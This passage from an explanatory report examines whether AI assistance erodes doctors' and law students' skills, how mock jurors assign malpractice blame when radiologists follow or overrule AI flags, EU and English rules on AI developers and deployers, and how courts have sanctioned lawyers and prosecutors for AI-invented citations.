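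The experienced Norwegians didn't find more polyps with AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, based on sizes the doctors estimated themselves. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. They had about 17 months' more experience in the last phase than in the first, so they might have improved without AI. If AI slowed their learning, that could have cancelled out the improvement. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

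Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 procedures over three years at one hospital in Japan, which had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but points out that the team included developers of the AI system.

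In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI (31) than with it (16), and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but it also makes the study less reassuring about skill, because a change in the mix of patients could hide a decline in skill.

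Only one study here compares doctors who trained with AI and doctors who trained without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that the doctors who trained with AI later had a detection rate 5.3 points higher. The study had only six doctors, so the difference could easily come from individual talent or teaching.

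Experienced colonoscopists seem unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill over a few months, but a temporary loss of attention is plausible. There is too little evidence on trainees to tell whether they acquire the skill.

### A trial with law students in Minnesota

University of Minnesota law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested a short-term version of the same worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). They expected that students who used AI to study a legal question would later understand it less well without the AI. They randomly assigned about 100 second- and third-year students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start or only for the final revision.

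Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks. They covered an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that stay attached to goods when their ownership changes.

| Task, in order | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
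| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's case | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

*AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, from Minnesota Law, reports that the early-AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time. The group showed no loss of comprehension and wrote better second memos than the comparison group, though both groups wrote those without AI. The advantage on the second memos disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes the better second memos to AI having helped the students understand the rule, an understanding they carried over.

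A simpler explanation also fits the data. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the early-AI group had better notes. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of what the students had understood, but six questions would reveal only a large difference. The trial is good evidence that AI did not leave these students lost, but weaker evidence that it improved their reasoning.

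The final task, in which everyone revised memos with AI, is closer to checking AI output. Weaker memos tended to improve and stronger ones to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left didn't notice the AI blurring their careful wording. Some of the pattern may be statistical, since memos with unusually high first scores tend to score lower when marked again, and no group revised without AI for comparison. Even so, the pattern suggests that people can miss errors that AI introduces into a text they wrote themselves an hour earlier.

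The Minnesota and Polish results differ mainly because the studies tested different things. The Minnesota students worked on one legal question for about three hours, and the researchers told them to compare the AI's summary with the sources and ask follow-up questions. The Polish doctors used AI for three months on a task that depends on sustained attention. An AI summary can teach a student a rule to use later, but a mark around one polyp does little to help a doctor find polyps in the next patient.

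The Minnesota team, replying to critics in Leiter Reports (2026), acknowledged that the highly structured tasks may partly explain the benefit. An associate whose supervising lawyer simply asks for a memo might let the AI do all of it. Schwarcz still considers long-term damage to lawyers' skills the biggest risk and says there are no data on it. He bans AI in his first-year classes because he thinks students have to learn to spot ambiguities and counterarguments themselves before they can question an AI's answer. In Thomson Reuters' *Law Student Pulse Survey 2026* (2026), 74% of respondents said that over-reliance on AI could make it harder to develop critical legal skills, though the survey measured opinion, not skill.

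### Ways to preserve the skill

Researchers have proposed several remedies, but none of the studies here randomly assigned professionals to one and then measured their unaided skill months later.

| Remedy | Whose job | Evidence that it preserves skill |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Hospital or firm, with human-factors engineers planning it | Indirect and mixed |
| Answering before seeing the AI | HCI designers, with the employer requiring it | Researchers have tested it for catching errors, not for keeping skill |
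| Skill tests without AI | Employers, law schools and professional bodies | None yet, and a test detects a loss without preventing it |

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call for deliberate practice with AI switched off, in routine work or simulation. They argue that some change in skills is harmless, because a doctor who puts less effort into spotting polyps can put more into exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider the change unsafe when institutions don't preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent or wrong. Two other correspondents, Levartovsky and Kopylov, want sessions without AI for trainees in particular.

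The Polish doctors already worked without AI on nearly half of their procedures, and their detection still fell. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix, and their detection did not fall. Days without AI may therefore not be enough, perhaps because doctors don't learn what they missed. Patients could also be worse off on those days if AI really does help doctors find more adenomas. Training on recorded procedures with known polyps would avoid that risk and could show doctors their mistakes immediately, but it wouldn't exercise the skill of steering the camera.

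Answering before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, gives professionals practice on every case and leaves a record of their unaided accuracy. This is easy to arrange for a scan or a legal question, but hard in colonoscopy, where a polyp may pass out of view within seconds. It also gives up much of the time that AI saves. To lose less time, a law firm could ask junior lawyers to do this on only one assignment a week, working out the rule from the cases and writing it down before they open the AI's summary.

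*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes audits of unaided competence as a safety measure, but acknowledges that researchers still have to validate them. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. Ordinary patient records would accumulate far too slowly to test individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures by the same doctor before AI and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the second period. A hospital could use patient records to monitor a large department, but it would need a standard set of recordings to test one doctor.

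Law schools can test people more easily because they already set exams. In socialscience.international's *Jason Schultz interview*, Schultz says New York University's law school is introducing assessments without AI, to check that students understand the law well enough to supervise AI, and separate assessments of how well they work with it. After graduation, the incentive to maintain the skill is weaker. Schwarcz says, by his own account a little cynically, that many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. A firm that pays for associates to practise without AI may also lose the benefit when they move to a competitor, so professional bodies may have to require every firm to provide this practice.

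## How law and juries divide responsibility in practice

When a patient sues over a missed diagnosis in the United States, a jury may have to decide whether the doctor took enough care. Researchers have few verdicts about AI to study because most malpractice cases settle in private and the rest take years, so they have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In these experiments, blame depends partly on how the hospital arranged the work, even when the mistake and the injury stay the same.

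### How an AI's result changes the blame

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published the first of two such experiments in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. 2 Minute Medicine reports that 1,334 American adults took part. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

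Participants read different accounts of the AI's role. The table shows the results for the brain bleed, as reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, and its all-clears are wrong at a stated rate | About a third |
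| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient's family when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, participants were only slightly less likely to side with the family, unless they also learned the AI's error rate. Learning the error rate also made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist when the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had overruled it.

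Some extra blame for overruling a correct flag is reasonable, because the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But a flag is weaker evidence if most flags are false, and participants who were not shown an error rate had to guess it. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", though the experiment did not test this explanation.

In a real trial, the effect of disclosing an AI's error rate would depend on which rate the jury heard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 45 of them along with 48 of the other 950. The radiologist's lawyer could truthfully say that more than half of the flags are false (48 of 93), and the patient's lawyer that the AI catches 90% of bleeds. At a hospital where only 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the same software would flag 9 of them and about 50 scans without a bleed, so about 85%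 of its flags would be false. A hospital that records its own false-flag rate therefore has better evidence for court than the developer's test results.

The risk of being blamed for overruling AI also gives radiologists a reason to agree with it. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing are too severe, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of needless follow-up. The harm could be worse in a suspected stroke, when doctors order a head scan partly to decide whether to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a bleed. A radiologist who accepts a falsely flagged bleed to avoid a lawsuit could deprive a patient of the drug.

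### Reading the scan twice

In the second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues changed the radiologist's routine. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding, and the patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

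The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* compares how 282 participants judged a radiologist who had used AI to read a patient's scan. Of the 142 who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it, 74 (52.9%) did. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the result for two readings was close to the result in cases without AI.

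The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, so participants were not rewarding a better result. They may have taken the second reading as a sign of effort, and they may also have respected the radiologist for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the second routine changed both the number of readings and when the radiologist saw the AI's result. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice and saw the AI's result both times, would have helped.

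Workflow design can thus change who is blamed, but less blame doesn't prove better care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect two readings to improve accuracy only "theoretically". In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that testing this would require radiologists to interpret the same cases under different workflows. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors gained no advantage from answering before they saw the AI's opinion.

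Jurors could also punish a hospital for a workflow that helps patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two, and screening caught a larger share of cancers. A woman whose cancer the single radiologist missed could truthfully tell a jury that the hospital had removed the second reader, and could say it did so to save time, even though the new workflow was at least as safe on average.

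A hospital should therefore compare having the same radiologist read each scan twice with other uses of that time. If the second reading adds one minute to each of 10,000 head scans a year, it takes 167 hours. With the error rates in the earlier example, the AI would flag about 925 of those scans. If the first radiologist overruled 500 of the flags, a colleague could spend five minutes on each of those scans, or 42 hours in total, and give an independent opinion. This seems more likely to find a missed bleed than asking the same person to look twice, though nobody has tested how jurors would view it.

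These experiments leave out much of a real trial. Participants answered alone online, without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Most importantly for dividing responsibility, the radiologist was the only defendant, so participants could not assign part of the fault to a hospital that allowed too little time or a developer whose software gave too many false alarms.

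### Laypeople and doctors in two legal systems

In Germany, judges rather than juries decide malpractice cases, and they usually rely on court-appointed medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared the judgements of 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. All read about a patient with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice.

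Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
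| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The AI's influence is clearest when comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 0.42 points lower if the AI had advised against it, and a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it. German physicians gave the AI's support more weight when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points), while German laypeople gave it almost none (0.07).

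Doctors have worried that the law would punish them for following unusual AI advice. In this study, accepting rather than rejecting a nonstandard recommendation made no meaningful difference to the doctor's rating, but rejecting a standard one lowered it in all three groups. The American result matches an earlier experiment from 2020, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

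The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues used a single cancer case, and their physicians, who came from four academic hospitals, may have had little experience as court experts. The study took the hospital's choice of AI as given, so it can't show how people would judge a hospital that had chosen badly.

The three experiments suggest that doctors are legally safest when they agree with an AI that recommends ordinary care. This gives them an incentive to agree, which is useful when the AI is right but adds to automation bias when it is wrong.

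### What developers and deployers owe under EU law

A mock juror judges one doctor after an injury, whereas the EU AI Act places duties on developers ("providers" in the Act) and deployers before any injury occurs. Most AI aids for diagnosis will count as high-risk under the Act because they are medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, and design it so that people can oversee it. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

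The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave its radiologists two minutes per scan could have trouble showing that it had supported them. But the Act sets no minimum reading time, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much is enough.

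Hospitals and developers don't yet owe these high-risk duties. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, give these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education. AI tools for judges are also in this group.
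- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could affect some public hospitals. The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

A developer that lawfully sells a system before its deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This is fair to developers who have already had a device approved, but it could discourage improvements. A developer that learned in 2029 that radiologists were overlooking its system's flags might hesitate to redesign the display if the change brought the whole product under the Act.

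Deployers can also become providers if they put their own brand on another company's system, substantially modify it or repurpose it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to read head scans could therefore take on a provider's duties, which few hospitals have the engineers to carry out.

An injured patient can get compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

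Several of its rules help patients who face a company with far more information:

- If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
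- A developer remains responsible for faults that arise from updates under its control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- A contract can't remove the developer's liability to the patient, even if it makes the doctor responsible for every decision.
- The developer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because a doctor's mistake also contributed. The developer can try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards.

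In the mock-jury case, the AI correctly flagged the bleed, so the patient would probably have no claim against the developer. That could change if the screen had displayed the flag where radiologists often overlooked it, because a product's presentation helps determine whether it is defective. A human-factors engineer who had watched radiologists use the screen would be a valuable witness for one side or the other.

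The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. So a client who loses a contract dispute because of a case the AI invented can't use the directive to sue the company that made the AI. The client would have to rely on a contract or on negligence law, and would normally sue the lawyer. Patients who want to sue a hospital or doctor for negligence still depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based AI claims in 2025.

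### Two safety cases for one system in England

England's health service divides the work of preventing harm more explicitly. In addition to the rules on medical devices, health software there is subject to two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the software is acceptably safe.

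For an AI that looks for brain bleeds, the manufacturer's log might list hazards such as small bleeds that the model misses, or alerts that arrive after the radiologist has signed the report. The hospital can use that log but has to add hazards from its own setting, such as an alert that may appear on a screen nobody watches at night, or a locum radiologist who may never have seen the software. Because the manufacturer can't discover these problems from its test data, the hospital can't rely on the manufacturer's safety case to rule them out.

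The standards fit the human-factors view well because they require the hospital to examine its own work system. But a safety officer can fill in a hazard log without watching anyone use the software. A log that listed "staff training" as the response to every hazard would meet the standards' formal requirements but protect few patients.

Neither standard determines who pays for an injury. The UK is also outside the new EU directive, and its main product liability law dates from 1987. Lawyers disagree about whether that law covers software that a company supplies without a physical product, so an English patient may find it easier to sue the hospital than the developer. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* describes a similar gap for language models, with little precedent for holding the organisations that deploy or maintain them liable, partly because many of the models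 carry disclaimers or advice to consult a professional.

### How courts respond to false citations

Courts have far more experience with lawyers' AI errors than with medical ones, because lawyers' errors reach the judge directly. Courts also have direct power over the lawyers who appear before them.

In a 2026 order, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware treated breaking a rule and deserving punishment as separate questions. The judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct after the court discovered that a 2025 brief cited authorities invented by AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer hired by an outside team that needs someone admitted to practise in that court. He said he had received the filing at the last minute,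 but took responsibility for its errors.

Sparing local counsel was reasonable if he had little chance to check the work and was honest about it. But he could have asked for more time or refused to file, and too much leniency would reward teams that send their drafts late. The finding of misconduct limits this problem by confirming that a late draft doesn't remove the duty to check.

Fines of this size probably encourage only the cheapest checks. The earlier brief with 20 citations had a 33% chance of containing an invented case. If a court notices half of the briefs that contain one and fines the lawyer $3,000, the average fine for not checking is about $500 per brief (0.33 × 0.5 × 3,000). Looking up every citation takes 20 minutes, or $100 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, so the check is worthwhile. If the brief is equally likely to misdescribe a real case, but the court notices only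 one such brief in ten, the average fine falls to about $100, while reading all 20 cases costs $1,000. A lawyer who cared only about fines would skip the reading. Most lawyers have stronger reasons to do it, because they want to protect their reputation and are loyal to the client.

The English High Court was more lenient with a senior Crown prosecutor who had relied on an invented case, the one that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. The prosecutor was deciding whether to continue the prosecution of a boy for an alleged offence when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) sets out how long the error lasted:

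- On 21 April 2026, the prosecutor wrote a record of the decision that cited the invented case, *R v J*, three times.
- On 27 April, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision.
- On 7 October, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) gave the record to the boy's lawyers, who found that the case did not exist.
- On 15 October, the prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the real decision did not contain her propositions either.
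- On 29 October, the High Court dismissed the boy's challenge.

The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that they reached this view by asking whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, whatever source the prosecutor had given, and rejecting the criticisms of those principles. The judgment did not explain how the citation got into the record or indicate any action against the prosecutor.

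Mock jurors and the High Court treated careless work differently because the jurors were judging the radiologist's care, while the High Court was deciding whether to overturn a prosecution. The patient's injury was the same in every version the jurors saw. For the High Court, a false citation mattered only if it had led to a wrong decision. That test is sensible for the boy's challenge, but it doesn't address the prosecutor's conduct or prevent invented cases from being cited again.

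English courts have stronger powers. In June 2025 the High Court set out how it could punish a lawyer for misusing AI. The mildest penalty was a public rebuke, and in the most serious cases the court could begin contempt proceedings or refer the lawyer to the police. Courts have not always used these powers against the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). In an earlier extradition case, the CPS's written grounds cited two invented authorities, which a junior barrister then repeated in a second document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the ruling did not indicate that the judge had applied the 2025 guidance on whether to take further action. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) notes that nobody identified the false cases at the permission stage, although the court already had them.

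Treating prosecutors more gently than private lawyers is hard to justify. Brian Flanagan, a law professor quoted by Bot Mutiny, argues that such errors are more serious when the professional works for the state, "because the power of the state is immense". The CPS said it had a strict AI policy, reviewed the incident and reminded staff to cite cases from trusted legal sources. A reminder is easy to issue, but software that looks up every citation before a supervisor confirms a decision would be more reliable. It would probably have caught the citation of *R v J* on 27 April, more than five months before the boy's lawyers saw it.

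### Two incidents, party by party

The tables set out what each party could know, what it could change and what it owes in December 2026. In the first incident, an AI correctly flags a brain bleed, the radiologist overrules it, and the patient suffers harm. Entries for the developer refer to EU law unless otherwise stated.

**A missed brain bleed**

| Party | Could know | Could change | Owes now |
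|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the AI's flags are wrong, and on which scans | The alert threshold and the information beside each flag | A device that meets medical device law; compensation if a defect caused the injury |
| Human-factors or HCI team | How radiologists respond to flags at their normal pace | The display, the order of reading and the handover to the treating doctor | Competent work for its employer, but rarely a separate legal duty to the patient |
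| Hospital | Its own false-flag rate, and how often radiologists overrule the AI | Reading time, staffing and second opinions | Reasonable care, and usually damages for employees' negligence; in England, its own safety case under DCB0160 |
| Radiologist | What the images show, and that the AI disagrees | Whether to look again, ask a colleague or record reasons | The care of a competent radiologist |
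| Regulator or court | Test results and incident reports; the evidence that each side presents | Conditions of sale and recalls; damages | Supervision of the device; a decision on fault and compensation |

In the second incident, a lawyer in a US federal court files a brief that cites an invented case.

**A false citation**

| Party | Could know | Could change | Owes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the tool invents or misdescribes cases | Whether the tool looks up each citation before displaying it | Mainly what its contract promises |
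| Human-factors or HCI team | Whether lawyers open the judgments behind the links | Where the source appears, and how the tool marks unchecked text | Competent work for its employer |
| Law firm | Who checks citations, when and for how long | Internal deadlines, staffing and checking software | Clear AI policies, training and supervision; usually damages for negligent work |
| Lawyer | Within a minute, whether the case exists | The filing, before and after submission | Reasonable inquiry before signing, and honesty with the court |
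| Court | What the brief says, and what the other side disputes | Penalties, and the questions it asks the firm | A fair hearing and a ruling based on real law |

The developer of a legal tool could remove invented cases for all its customers at once, but it has no duty to the court and may have none to the client. It therefore falls to the law firm to demand automatic checks when it buys the tool.

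The human-factors team often has the best information about how people use a system, but legal responsibility for its work falls mainly on its employer. This can discourage employers from asking for that information. If an engineer reports in writing that radiologists are dismissing correct flags at night, a patient's lawyer could later use the report to show that the hospital knew. England's DCB0160 weakens this reason for not asking, because it requires the hospital to look for such hazards and record them anyway. A hospital that ignored the engineer's report would be in a worse legal position than one that had never asked, but one that acted on it would have good evidence of care.
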